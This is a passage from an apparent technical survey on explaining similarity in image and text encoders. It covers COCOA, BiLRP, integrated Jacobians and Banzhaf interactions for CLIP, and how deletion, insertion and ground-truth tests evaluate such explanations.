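Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on SimCLR trained on ImageNet, on SimSiam (another label-free method) trained on CIFAR-10, and on their X-ray network. Each corpus contained 100 training images from one class, and each foil contained 1,500 random training images. Their formula requires about 1,060 foil images for encoders without negative coordinates, and about 4,240 for other encoders, to keep the error in the foil's average cosine below 0.05 with 99% probability.

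They ranked the pixels of each test image by their scores. For the insertion test, they started with a blurred copy and restored the highest-scoring pixels first. For the deletion test, they started with the original and blurred those pixels first. At each step, they recorded the probability that a classifier on top of the encoder gave to the corpus's class. High insertion scores and low deletion scores are better. These are the insertion scores with RISE:

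| Encoder's data and corpus | Self-similarity (RELAX) | Self-similarity with foil | Corpus without foil | COCOA | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same class as the image | 0.396 | 0.424 | 0.394 | 0.456 | 0.269 |
| CIFAR-10, same class | 0.630 | 0.632 | 0.588 | 0.663 | 0.329 |
| X-rays, same class | 0.704 | 0.730 | 0.701 | 0.840 | 0.624 |
| ImageNet, another class | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
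| CIFAR-10, another class | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.086 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| X-rays, another class | 0.330 | 0.307 | 0.497 | 0.590 | 0.406 |

When the corpus came from the image's own class, using it without a foil was no better than RELAX, which uses only the image itself. The improvement came from combining the corpus with a foil. When the corpus came from another class, RELAX did worse than random scores, because it highlights what makes a dog photograph look like itself, not what makes it look like a cat. COCOA's result on ImageNet was twice that of random scores in this case, but the probability of the other class was still only about 0.001.

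COCOA did not have the best score in every comparison. With Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and a corpus of the same class, its insertion score was 0.386, against 0.403 for self-similarity, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. COCOA had the best deletion score in that test, 0.230 against 0.249. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test with dot products instead of cosines, COCOA also had the best insertion score.

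The comparison with RELAX is not entirely fair, because COCOA received 100 labelled examples of the class whose probability the test measures, while RELAX received none and is used to answer a different question. A heatmap for the classifier's own probability would be a closer competitor, but the comparison did not include one. The results show that the examples can direct an explanation towards a chosen class, but not that COCOA explains a class better than an ordinary attribution method applied to a classifier.

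The method does not need many examples. Lin and colleagues found that even one corpus image could work well, and that results were similar for all corpora of 20 or more images. Varying the foil's size between 100 and 5,000 images made little difference.

### Altered copies of a photograph

A corpus of one image is enough to study the alterations used in contrastive learning. Lin and colleagues wanted to see which parts of an altered copy keep it close to the original in SimCLR's latent space. They used the original as the corpus and 1,500 random photographs as the foil. The altered copies included flipped, cropped, grey and recoloured ones. They also tried covering part of the image and rotating it by 90 degrees, which SimCLR had not been trained on.

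For a photograph of an English springer, a breed of dog, the heatmaps highlighted the face in every copy that a linear classifier labelled correctly. The classifier labelled the rotated copy as a llama, and that copy's heatmap highlighted the dog's body instead. For a photograph of someone playing a French horn, the important region was the horn's tubing. When the researchers covered the tubing, the classifier misclassified the photograph and the heatmap highlighted only the player's face.

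Lin and colleagues describe the highlighted regions as preserving the class. The horn example supports this better than the dog example, because covering the horn's tubing changed the classifier's answer. For the dog, the heatmaps show only that the face kept the copies similar to the original. To find out whether the face also determined the class, someone would have to cover it and run the classifier again. The change in the horn's heatmap is not surprising in itself, because a heatmap cannot highlight tubing that is no longer visible.

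### Captions as the corpus

CLIP places images and captions in the same latent space, so the user can write a corpus instead of collecting one. For the corpus, Lin and colleagues used a caption such as "This is a photo of a bicycle". The foil was either a single caption of the same form or captions for the other classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used RISE with 20,000 masks per photograph, four times as many as in the earlier tests.

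In a photograph of a bicycle and a car, the heatmap highlighted whichever of the two the caption named. In other photographs, it highlighted a bee rather than a flower and a dog rather than a cat. Lin and colleagues call this zero-shot object localisation, meaning that the method finds objects without training on their locations. They showed a few photographs and did not measure how accurately the heatmaps located the objects.

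They also report that the method could find either the mountain or the clouds in the same photograph, depending on which was the corpus and which was the foil. These two results are not independent, because swapping the corpus and the foil reverses the sign of the target. Apart from sampling error, RISE must therefore produce the same heatmap with its signs reversed.

When there is one caption on each side, the target is proportional to the log-odds of a CLIP classifier that chooses between the two captions, so the heatmap also explains that classifier's output.

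The foil also helps when different kinds of vectors in a shared latent space are not fully aligned, as with CLIP's image and text vectors. Betti and colleagues found the same problem with location and text vectors, so they subtracted the average from each kind before describing locations with nouns. A foil made of captions makes a similar correction to the text vectors, because anything the corpus and foil captions' vectors have in common cancels out.

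The explanation still depends on the attribution method. Betti and colleagues cite findings that Grad-CAM heatmaps for CLIP can be noisy and highlight the background. They used CLIP Surgery, which changes how the trained model computes its output in order to produce clearer heatmaps, whereas RISE leaves the model unchanged. A clearer heatmap from a modified model does not necessarily explain the original model better.

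### Choosing the examples

One objection to COCOA is that its explanation depends on the chosen examples. Suppose the corpus is a zebra on grass and the foil is a horse. A's scores for stripes, hooves and grass are 4, 2 and 0 if the horse is also on grass, but 4, 2 and 9 if it is on bare ground. The user may describe both comparisons as "zebra rather than horse", but grass is irrelevant in the first and the most important feature in the second.

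Van Fraassen would not count this as a defect, because changing the foil changes the question. In his view, even an omniscient being would have no single, complete explanation independent of its interests. For Goodman, too, a claim of similarity must specify the respect in which things are similar, and the corpus and foil help to specify it. The practical danger is that users may choose examples that don't match the question they meant to ask. Someone who wants to know about the animal should choose a foil with similar backgrounds, and anyone who publishes such a heatmap should also publish the examples.

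With a random foil, the explanation shows what makes an image resemble the corpus rather than a typical photograph in the collection. If zebras appear on grass more often than other subjects do, the explanation may credit the grass. The foil may also contain images from the corpus's own class, as it did in the X-ray test, but this is less of a problem. If the corpus is representative of its class and a share p of the foil belongs to that class, d is (1 − p) times the direction obtained without those images. A linear method's scores then all shrink by the same factor and keep their order.

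A mixed corpus can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues proved that if a corpus consists of several groups, its target is the average of the groups' targets, weighted by their sizes. With a corpus of B and C and no foil, A's scores are 4 for stripes, 2 for hooves and 4.5 for grass. All of A's similarity to C comes from the animal, and three quarters of its similarity to B comes from the grass, but from the averaged scores A seems to resemble the corpus about equally in its animal and its ground. With nine copies of B for every copy of C, grass would get 8.1, and C would have little effect on the explanation.

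The user can check for this by rescaling the corpus vectors to length 1 and averaging them. The average has length 1 if all the vectors point the same way and is shorter otherwise. For B and C, its length is 0.81. If the average is short, explaining each group separately may be more informative. Lin and colleagues suggest that methods for discovering concepts automatically could help users find coherent corpora.

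### Examples that the encoder cannot distinguish

COCOA cannot explain similarity to a corpus if the model has learned nothing about what the corpus examples have in common. Lin and colleagues describe this limitation as fundamental. The zebra encoder, for instance, has no feature for saddles. If the corpus contains saddled horses on grass and the foil contains unsaddled horses on grass, every example has the vector (1, 3). The direction d is then (0, 0), and every feature gets a score of 0.

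With a real encoder, two small sets of photographs will almost always have slightly different average latent vectors, even if the encoder does not represent the property meant to separate them. The attribution method will still divide this accidental difference among the pixels. Lin and colleagues coloured each heatmap from its own lowest score to its own highest, so a tiny difference can look as striking as a large one.

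They leave it to future work to detect whether a representation contains information about a corpus. One simple check is to set aside some corpus and foil examples, compute d from the rest, and see whether the held-out corpus examples have higher dot products with d than the held-out foil examples do. If they don't, the user can learn little from the heatmap about the property they had in mind. If they do, the encoder separates the two sets, but perhaps by some other difference between them, such as the ground.

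## Explaining similarity as a relation between two inputs

In the comparison of the zebra on grass (A) with the horse on grass (B), A's stripes get a score of 2, although the horse has no stripes. Scores for A's features alone do not show which of B's features account for that score. Finding out requires a pair attribution, which divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image.

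### Why similarity splits into pairs

A linear encoder multiplies its input x by a matrix W, so each feature adds its own fixed vector to the result. In the zebra example, stripes add (2, 0), hooves (1, 0) and grass (0, 3). If wᵢ is the vector for feature i, the dot product of two inputs' vectors expands into

(Wx) · (Wx′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xᵢ x′ⱼ

Every term multiplies a feature of one input by a feature of the other. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, took this expansion as their starting point for explaining similarity in neural networks. For A and B, the terms are:

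| A's features | B's hooves | B's grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hooves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum | 3 | 9 | 12 |

A's stripes pair with B's hooves because both features move a vector in the same direction. The sums on the right are the scores that A's features get when B stays fixed, and they don't show this pairing. A second heatmap for B wouldn't show it either, because both sets of sums would not change if stripes–grass had a score of 2, hooves–grass 1, grass–hooves 3 and grass–grass 6.

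Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, describe the general relation between feature scores and pair scores for Integrated Gradients. Applying the method once gives each feature a score, and applying it again to each score divides that score among pairs of features. A feature's pair scores add up to its single score, but the single scores don't determine the pair scores. The paper's examples are models with one input, such as a predictor of Taipei house prices in which distance to the metro, number of nearby shops and latitude seemed to act jointly. In a dot product of two linear encodings, every effect depends jointly on features of both inputs. For example, grass in A adds 9 to the dot product if B also shows grass, and nothing otherwise.

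Opitz and colleagues conclude that methods with one score per feature "do not suffice" for similarity. That is right if the goal is to learn which features of A go with which features of B. But the scores 2, 1 and 9 still correctly describe what happens when someone changes A and keeps B fixed, and a method like COCOA needs only that.

Rotating the latent space leaves the similarity and the pair table unchanged, but rescaling a coordinate changes both. For example, dividing the grass coordinate by 3 lowers the grass–grass score from 9 to 1.

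### Passing relevance back through the layers

Real encoders are not linear, so the vector that a feature adds depends on the rest of the input. Eberle and colleagues first considered a simple substitute for the expansion, called Hessian × Product:

Rᵢⱼ = xᵢ x′ⱼ × ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ

Here y is the similarity, and the second derivative measures how much the effect of feature i in one input changes with feature j in the other. In networks where doubling the input doubles the output, these scores add up exactly to the similarity. But in deep networks, derivatives become large and erratic, which makes the scores noisy.

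Their own method, BiLRP, replaces the derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique that a team including two of them had introduced for classifiers in 2015. BiLRP works as follows:

1. Run both inputs through the encoder and pick one coordinate of the resulting vectors.
2. Pass the first input's value on that coordinate back through the network, one layer at a time, giving each unit a share that reflects its contribution to the units above it. At the bottom, the value is split among the input features.
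3. Do the same for the second input.
4. Multiply each score from the first input by each score from the second, which gives a table of pairs.
5. Repeat this for every coordinate and add up the tables.

In the first coordinate of the zebra encoder, A's value of 3 splits into 2 from stripes and 1 from hooves, and B's value of 1 comes entirely from hooves. Multiplying these contributions gives 2 for stripes–hooves and 1 for hooves–hooves. The second coordinate gives 3 × 3 = 9 for grass–grass.

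The rule for the shares in step 2 is

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ ρ(wⱼₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢ ρ(wᵢₖ) ] Rₖ, where ρ(w) = w + γ max(w, 0)

The activation of unit j is aⱼ, and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the layer above. The user chooses γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. If a unit with a value of 1 receives 3 from one unit below and −2 from another, their scores with γ = 0 are 3 and −2. With γ = 0.5, the positive contribution counts as 4.5, so the scores are 1.8 and −0.8. They still add up to 1 but are less extreme. Eberle and colleagues proved that γ = 0 gives the same scores as Hessian × Product, so the improvement over that simpler method depends on the user's choice of γ.

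The original derivation of BiLRP passes relevance between pairs of units, one from each input. At each layer, it approximates the relevance of a pair by a second-order Taylor expansion and keeps the terms that involve one unit from each input. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units, which makes this impractical for large networks. The five steps above provably give exactly the same scores with only two backward passes per coordinate.

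BiLRP's scores add up exactly to the dot product if the network uses ReLU and has no biases, which are constants that a unit adds whatever its input. Suppose the zebra encoder's first coordinate were 2s + h + 1. A's vector would be (4, 3), B's would be (2, 3), and their dot product would be 17. If the constant's share isn't redistributed to the features, the scores for the feature pairs add up to only 12. The other 5 comes from products that involve the constant.

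Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, using the last feature layer before its classification layers. For a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, that layer has 8,192 values, so a full explanation would need 16,384 backward passes. They added a random projection that reduced the vectors to 100 coordinates, so the scores strictly explain the similarity of the shortened vectors. They also grouped the pixels into blocks of 8 by 8. In the resulting pictures, lines connect the paired regions, such as the eyes of two different birds, and some lines join regions that a viewer would not have expected. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) applies BiLRP to historical material with γ = 0, which makes it equivalent to the simple method in ReLU networks.

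Most current text encoders are transformers, for which LRP needs further rules. A transformer computes attention weights, which determine how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words, and it rescales its vectors between layers. Both steps depend on the input in a way that stops LRP's scores from adding up. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) solved most of this problem by treating the attention weights and rescaling factors as constants during the backward passes. The remaining discrepancy was due to the model's bias terms. Because the attention weights are held constant, a word gets no credit for directing attention towards another word.

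Vasileiou and Eberle added up the pair scores by part of speech over 1,379 pairs of sentences. In one version of BERT, whose similarities agreed poorly with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.20), the largest positive totals came from nouns paired with nouns, with verbs, and with a separator that the software adds to every text. The separator has no meaning of its own, so part of the similarity came from something all sentences share.

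### Averaging slopes between a blank input and the real one

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended Integrated Gradients to pairs. Each of the two inputs, a and b, gets a baseline called a reference input, rₐ or r_b. For sentences, they used a string of padding tokens, which normally fill unused positions. The derivation starts from four similarities:

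f(a, b) − f(rₐ, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(rₐ, r_b)

This combination removes the similarity that remains when either input is blank, and leaves what the two inputs contribute jointly. It equals the sum of the following score over all pairs of features i and j:

Aᵢⱼ = (a − rₐ)ᵢ × [ Σₖ (Jₐ)ₖᵢ (J_b)ₖⱼ ] × (b − r_b)ⱼ

The number (Jₐ)ₖᵢ is the average slope of coordinate k with respect to feature i, along the straight line from the reference to the input. These averages form the integrated Jacobian. The formula splits into one factor per input because the encoder processes each input separately. The formula would not work for a model that processes both texts together.

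In the zebra example, the slopes are constant and the featureless image has the vector (0, 0), so the scores are again 2, 1 and 9. The references matter when a blank input has a nonzero vector. With the extra constant in the first coordinate, the featureless image has the vector (1, 0). The similarity is then 17, but the pair scores add up to 12, which is the result of combining the four similarities as 17 − 2 − 4 + 1.

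The exact version of the method removes this gap by changing the model. It subtracts the reference's vector from every vector, so that a blank input maps to zero. In the example, A and B return to (3, 3) and (1, 3), and their actual similarity is 12. The cosine with a zero vector is undefined, so the exact version uses the dot product instead. Because these changes alter the similarities, Möller and colleagues had to fine-tune the encoders again.

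They call the loss of accuracy modest. Measured by cosine, their best adjusted encoder had a rank correlation of 0.859 with human similarity ratings, against 0.876 for the standard version. But the pair scores explain the dot product, for which the adjusted encoder's correlation was 0.826. A user who needs exact explanations therefore accepts a drop of about 0.05 from the standard version, rather than 0.02.

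The approximate version leaves the encoder unchanged and assumes that the three terms with a blank input are close to zero. Opitz and colleagues report that its scores correlate well with the exact ones. Anyone can check the assumption for a given pair by computing the three terms.

The averaging causes another error, which shrinks as the number of steps along the line grows. For one sentence encoder, 50 steps gave an average error of 0.005 when the similarity was divided among the vectors at the ninth layer. At the seventh layer, reaching a comparable error took 1,000 steps, and closer to the input the error had not settled after 2,500. Researchers therefore often divide the similarity among the vectors in a late layer instead of among the words. By that layer, each word's vector also contains information about its neighbours, so a high score for "coffee" and "coffee" may partly reflect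 the words around them.

Möller and colleagues found that pair scores in their sentence encoder were often negative, about 38% at layer 11. The word "poorly", for instance, lowered the similarity of two sentences when only one of them contained it. On average, the strongest 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the similarity, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so for many sentences their sum was far from the total. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of all pairs. Highlighting a few strong pairs may therefore mislead readers about a sentence encoder, even when every score is correct.

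### Pairing words with parts of a picture

The two encoders can differ. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, applies the approximate version to CLIP, with a black image and padding tokens as references. This gives a score for each pair of a word and an image patch. Selecting a word gives a heatmap for that word alone, and selecting a region of the image shows which words go with it.

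One test used captions that mention an object visible once in the photograph. In 79% of cases with OpenAI's original CLIP, the patch that scored highest for the object's name was inside the hand-drawn box around the object. For a version of CLIP trained on a public dataset, the figure was 63%, rising to 83% after further training on similar photographs and captions without any information about where the objects were.

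When a caption mentioned two different objects in a photograph, the score between a word and its own object was positive 97% of the time. The score between a word and the other object was negative 66% of the time, meaning that the mismatch lowered the similarity. Many of the exceptions were scenes such as kitchens and tennis courts, where the same objects nearly always appear together. The training captions for such scenes may provide little signal for learning which word belongs to which object.

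Moeller and colleagues also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one. The score between that word and the object's region fell in 95% of examples in a small handmade set and 74% in a larger, program-generated set. Since the picture stayed the same, this supports treating the scores as evidence of how the model uses a particular word.

### Patches and words as players in one game

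*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* uses no gradients. It treats all the patches of the image and all the words of the caption as players in one cooperative game, as Shapley values do with the features of a single input. The value of a group of players is the cosine that the model returns when only those patches and words are visible. The method then looks for numbers that predict this value for any group M:

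cosine for M ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where the first sum runs over the players in M and the second over the pairs of players in M. The number e₀ is a constant, eᵢ is the separate effect of a patch or word, and eᵢⱼ is the additional effect of a pair. A pair can consist of a word and a patch, two words or two patches.

The method fits the numbers by least squares on randomly masked inputs, in which each patch or word stays visible with probability p. If p is 0.5, every mask counts equally. A higher p gives more weight to inputs with little missing, which are more like the images and captions in the model's training data. In tests on CLIP, p = 0.7 better explained the effect of removing up to half of the input, and p = 0.3 better explained the effect of removing more.

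The method can use many masks because the two encoders work separately. A program can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, then compute a cosine for each of the million combinations. This made the whole procedure about five times as fast as masking both inputs together each time. The number of pairs is a harder limit. One version of CLIP divides an image into 196 patches, which together with 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. For inputs of this size, the method can first pick the 72 patches and tokens with the strongest separate scores and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them.

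In one test, the researchers joined pictures of four different objects into one image and wrote captions that named one to four of them. They then measured what share of the total strength of the word–patch scores had the right sign, positive in the named object's own picture and negative in the others.

| Method, applied to CLIP | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, one score per patch or word | 0.70 | 0.37 |
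| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The test almost guarantees a low result for Shapley values with four objects, because a single score per patch cannot be positive for one word and negative for another. The comparison between the other two methods is more informative. Integrated Jacobians did better when the caption named several objects, but worse at predicting which groups of patches and words would give a high or low similarity. The paper attributes this to integrated Jacobians leaving out the effects of single features and of pairs within one input. On the same test, the newer encoder SigLIP-2 scored 0.89 to 0.90 with Banzhaf interactions, against 0.81 to 0.85 for a CLIP model of the same size.

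The zebra encoder with the extra constant shows where the methods differ. Its dot product for A and B is 17, and every method gives the pairs 2, 1 and 9:

| Method | Similarity explained | Pair scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLRP, γ = 0 | 17 | 12 | 5, unassigned |
| Integrated Jacobians, exact | 12, after changing the encoder | 12 | 0 |
| Integrated Jacobians, approximate | 17 | 12 | 5, assumed to be near zero |
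| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, using the dot product | 17 | 12 | 4 for single features, 1 for the constant |

Only the Banzhaf method includes the remainder in the explanation. In this example, A's stripes get 2 of the remainder, A's hooves get 1 and B's hooves get 1, because each also combines with the other image's constant.

Users can turn Banzhaf pair scores into a single score per feature by taking eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ. For the original encoder and p = 0.5, each feature in a pair gets half of the pair's score, so A's grass and B's grass get 4.5 each and all the scores add up to 12. With p = 0.7, they would add up to 16.8, so these single scores are not generally complete, as Shapley values are.

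### Predicting where people look

Besides explaining a similarity, pair scores can assign a region of a picture to each word as a sentence unfolds. In a 1999 experiment, Altmann and Kamide showed people a scene and played them a sentence about it. After hearing "The boy will eat", people tended to look at the cake, the only edible object in the scene, before the sentence mentioned it. After "The boy will move", they looked at various objects a boy could move.

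Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, tested whether pair scores from CLIP show the same pattern. They used the original 18 scenes, each with two sentences, and four CLIP models without further training. For every sentence, they computed integrated Jacobians and added up the scores of the words up to a given point. They set negative totals to zero and scaled the rest to sum to 1 over the picture. They measured the preference for the target object, such as the cake, as its score minus the average score of the other objects.

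Before the sentence named the target, this preference was 0.27 higher after a restrictive verb like "eat" than after a verb like "move". The difference was significant in each of the four models. After the noun, it shrank to 0.03 and was no longer significant, as one would expect if the verb matters only until the object is known. The effect was clear only in scores that compared the words with the picture; a comparison that used only CLIP's text encoder, with a written label for each object, found a weak trend that was not significant.

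This does not show that CLIP predicts the next word. Shankar and colleagues point out that "eat" and pictures of cake may simply occur together in the training data, and that the 1999 experiment cannot rule out a similar association in people. The word "cake" could also influence the score for "eat", because the researchers encoded the complete sentence and explained its similarity to the picture. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so the vector for "eat" contains nothing about "cake", but the noun could still affect the score in the layers that combine the words. Encoding the unfinished sentence would be a stricter test.

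Some choices also favoured a positive result. The researchers tried several ways of handling negative scores, and the main text reports the one that worked best. They left out a fifth model because its scores for the target were already negative at the verb. They compared against the general pattern of the 1999 results, not the eye movements of individual people.

### What is gained and lost

A pair table contains information that two heatmaps lack, but it is much harder to read. If an encoder divides each photograph into 196 patches, the table for two photographs has 38,416 pairs. People usually select a region in one image and view its scores in the other, so they see only the pairs for that region and may miss a strong pair elsewhere.

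Computing the tables also takes many backward passes. For an encoder with 768 coordinates, BiLRP needs 1,536 per pair of inputs. Integrated Jacobians need that many at each step along the line, or 76,800 for 50 steps.

The simplest way to adapt a pair table from the dot product to cosine similarity is to divide every score by the product of the two vectors' lengths, but the resulting scores can mislead about the effect of removing a feature. For A and B, the scores are 0.15 for stripes–hooves, 0.07 for hooves–hooves and 0.67 for grass–grass, which add up to the cosine of 0.89. The only pair involving A's stripes has a positive score, yet removing the stripes raises the cosine to 1.00. This happens because removing the stripes shortens A's vector, while the division treats its length as fixed.

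An alternative is to include the rescaling to length 1 in the encoder before computing integrated Jacobians. Then even a blank input has a vector of length 1. The approximate version assumes that the blank input's similarity to another input is zero, which is now true only if the two vectors happen to be at right angles.

The change in length also makes features of the same image depend on one another. If A shows only grass, adding stripes raises its cosine with B from 0.95 to 0.96. If A shows grass and hooves, adding stripes lowers it from 1.00 to 0.89. A table that pairs one feature from each image cannot show this dependence. With dot products, the stripes add 2 in both cases. Banzhaf interactions can include a score for stripes and hooves in A, so they suit cosines better.

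Other effects involve three features at once. In one example, Möller and colleagues compare a sentence that calls coffee "not good" with one that calls it "bad". The model relates "not good" to "bad", but neither "not" nor "good" means "bad" by itself. A pair table has to split this joint effect between two pairs, "not" with "bad" and "good" with "bad". Banzhaf interactions add a score for "not" with "good", but they also cover only pairs, so they have no score for all three words together.

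### Whether a match explains a similarity

For a linear encoder, the pair table is just the dot product written out in full. One could object that writing 12 as 2 + 1 + 9 explains nothing. Möller and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their scores can show which pairs are relevant to a prediction, but not why.

The parts contain information that the total lacks. Someone who knows only that the dot product is 12 cannot tell what would happen if the grass disappeared from B. The table implies that the dot product would fall to 3, and running the encoder on the altered photograph confirms it. The table also shows that A's stripes would add nothing to its similarity with a horse whose hooves are hidden, which few people would guess. These claims about what affects the similarity can be false in a nonlinear encoder, so they give more information than the similarity score alone.

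Stripes pair with hooves because both features feed the encoder's first coordinate, but the table does not show this. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians compute a separate table for each coordinate and lose this information when they add the tables up. Keeping the tables separate would show which coordinate links two features, though a user would still need a name for that coordinate, as when splitting a similarity over named components. Explaining why the encoder has such a coordinate would require examining its training.

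The word "match" can also imply more than a score supports. In one example of Banzhaf interactions, the strongest pair in a CLIP model is the caption word "doll" and an image patch containing the word "dollar". In the gaze study, "eat" has high scores with pictures of cake, which it does not resemble. A positive pair score means that two features together raise the similarity. They may do so because they show the same object, often occur together, or share some letters. Finding out which requires changing one of the features and computing the similarity again, for example after replacing "dollar" in the picture with a different word.

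## How explanations of similarity are tested

Removing the grass from the zebra photograph (A) and running the encoder again tests whether the grass matters for the photograph's similarity to the horse (B). To compare explanation methods, researchers choose what to measure after each change, repeat the check on many inputs, and combine the results into a score. Wickstrøm and colleagues noted that researchers have not agreed on a score for classifiers, and that there is even less agreement for representations.

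### Removing and restoring features

Lin and colleagues evaluated COCOA with insertion and deletion tests, which plot a number from the model against the share of features restored or removed. The score is the area under this curve. If the explanation ranks the features well, the number rises quickly during insertion, giving a large area, and falls quickly during deletion, giving a small one.

Another test measures how far the vector moves when part of the input is removed, ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖. Removing the grass from A moves its vector by 3, removing the stripes by 2 and removing the hooves by 1, so an explanation of the whole vector should rank grass first. This test needs no labels, but its result, like the scores from label-free importance and RELAX, depends on how the encoder scales its coordinates.

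The size of the removed region matters too. In *CI-JEPA*, Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026) measured how far edits to an image moved its vector, to test an encoder rather than an explanation. They trained the encoder on photographs of flowers to predict how certain edits would change its vectors. Covering the centre of the flower moved the vector by 4.42 on average, tinting the background by 3.48 and blurring the background by 2.83. They had hoped for this order, since an encoder for flowers should respond most to the flower. They did not measure the shifts in other encoders, so the figures don't show that their training made the encoder more selective. They also warn that the edits differed in strength and area and may have left visible traces, which could also explain the order. A test of heatmaps has the same problem with area unless every method removes the same number of pixels.

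### Choosing what to measure

The obvious measure in a deletion test is the explanation target itself. Lin and colleagues first measured similarity to the same corpus and foil they had used to make COCOA's heatmaps. COCOA had the best scores with every attribution method, encoder and dataset. They call this a useful check but an unsurprising result, because the target was "exactly the same as this evaluation metric".

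A test that measures similarity to a corpus is circular when it is used to compare methods that explain different targets. RELAX explains an image's similarity to itself, so it will usually lose such a comparison even if its heatmaps are correct. The test can still fairly compare two attribution methods, such as RISE and Integrated Gradients, when both explain the same target.

The zebra example shows how the quantity measured can determine which explanation scores better. Label-free importance ranks A's features as grass, stripes, hooves, while an explanation of the zebra classifier's log-odds ranks them as stripes, hooves, grass. The table gives the area under the deletion curve divided by the number of steps, so lower is better.

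| Order of removal | Dot product with A's original vector | Probability of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, stripes, hooves | 7.0 | 0.48 |
| Stripes, hooves, grass | 10.0 | 0.27 |

Each ranking wins on the number it was made to explain, and both are correct.

To avoid the circularity, Lin and colleagues also measured the probability that a classifier assigned to the corpus's class. They consider this the more interesting test, since they had not designed COCOA for it. But a classifier learns from labels, so it relies on whatever separates the classes. The zebra classifier's output does not depend on the ground, so a test based on it would give a lower score to a heatmap that highlights the grass, although the grass contributes more to A's vector than anything else. Such a test can show that a heatmap finds the pixels that matter for a class, but it is weaker evidence about the pixels that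 matter for a similarity.

Wickstrøm and colleagues used a classifier with even less connection to the encoder. They explained the vectors of three ResNet-50 encoders but scored the heatmaps with AlexNet, an older network. Their score is the correlation between the size of the pixels' attributions and the uncertainty in AlexNet's probabilities. For SimCLR, RELAX scored 20.2 and the average gradient scored 14.8. This is good evidence for RELAX only if AlexNet and SimCLR depend on the same parts of an image, and a user would need the explanation to find out whether they do.

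Another test was whether the heatmaps fell on objects that people had marked in the photographs. On one collection, the highest-scoring pixel was inside an object for 68.7% of images with RELAX and 59.9% with the average gradient, again for SimCLR. But an encoder may depend on the background, as the hand-designed method did when it responded to a cord on a staircase. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the cord would lower the score.

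### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features creates images that may be unlike any in the model's training data. Freiesleben and König object that models behave unreliably on such inputs. Two models that fit the same data equally well can give different outputs for them. When the score drops during a deletion test, the removed pixels may have mattered, or the network may just handle damaged images badly. Freiesleben and König accept that strange inputs are useful for finding bugs, but argue that for most other purposes, people want to know how a model behaves on the kind of data it was built for.

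Lin and colleagues' results may show this problem. On all three datasets, when the corpus came from the image's own class, COCOA did better with RISE than with Integrated Gradients on the insertion test but worse on the deletion test.

| X-rays, corpus of the image's own class | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| COCOA with RISE | 0.840 | 0.415 |
| COCOA with Integrated Gradients | 0.807 | 0.330 |

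One possible explanation is that RISE marks connected regions, while Integrated Gradients often marks scattered pixels. Replacing scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole image, which may disrupt a network's output regardless of what those pixels showed. If so, the deletion test partly measures how disruptive the pattern of replaced pixels is.

Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that masking can shift the distribution of pixel values, but report that this did not affect their explanations. They tested this by filling the hidden areas with random noise instead of black, matching the noise to the average brightness and spread at each pixel position in the data. The scores for how well the explanations fell on marked objects changed by at most three percentage points, and black did slightly better overall.

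This reply answers only part of the objection. A patch of noise preserves the statistics of single pixels, but it looks no more like a natural photograph than a black patch does. The check also measured agreement with marked objects, which could stay the same even if the encoder treated both kinds of damaged image abnormally. The objection is weaker for encoders trained on images with hidden patches, if the test hides patches in the same way.

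The way a network is trained can change test results without changing the quality of the explanations. Arrighi and colleagues found that heatmaps for networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss did better on a deletion test than heatmaps for ordinary classifiers, with smaller areas under the curve (0.27 against 0.37 on CIFAR-10, and 0.10 against 0.17 on a set of larger photographs). They point out that contrastive training may make networks more reliable on unusual inputs. Deleting parts of an image creates such inputs, so the test would then work better on those networks even if their heatmaps were no more faithful. The networks also differed in accuracy, which may have affected the scores.

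Some tests deal with damaged images by training the model on them. ROAR retrains the model after removing the pixels, while F-Fidelity fine-tunes it. Both take extra computation, and both produce scores for a changed model, which may rely on different image features from the model that the heatmap explains.

### Models with a known answer

Freiesleben and König argue that a benchmark needs a ground truth, a correct answer to compare with, and that explanation research usually has none. Eberle and colleagues created a ground truth for similarity by writing a simple rule that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits. The correct explanation of a count is a table that marks the matching digits.

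They then trained a small network to reproduce the count as a dot product of two vectors. To make the task harder, they represented the digits as overlapping patterns of ten numbers. The mean squared error fell to 0.001, so the network was typically wrong by about 0.03 of a match. They applied several explanation methods to the network and measured the cosine similarity between each method's table and the correct one.

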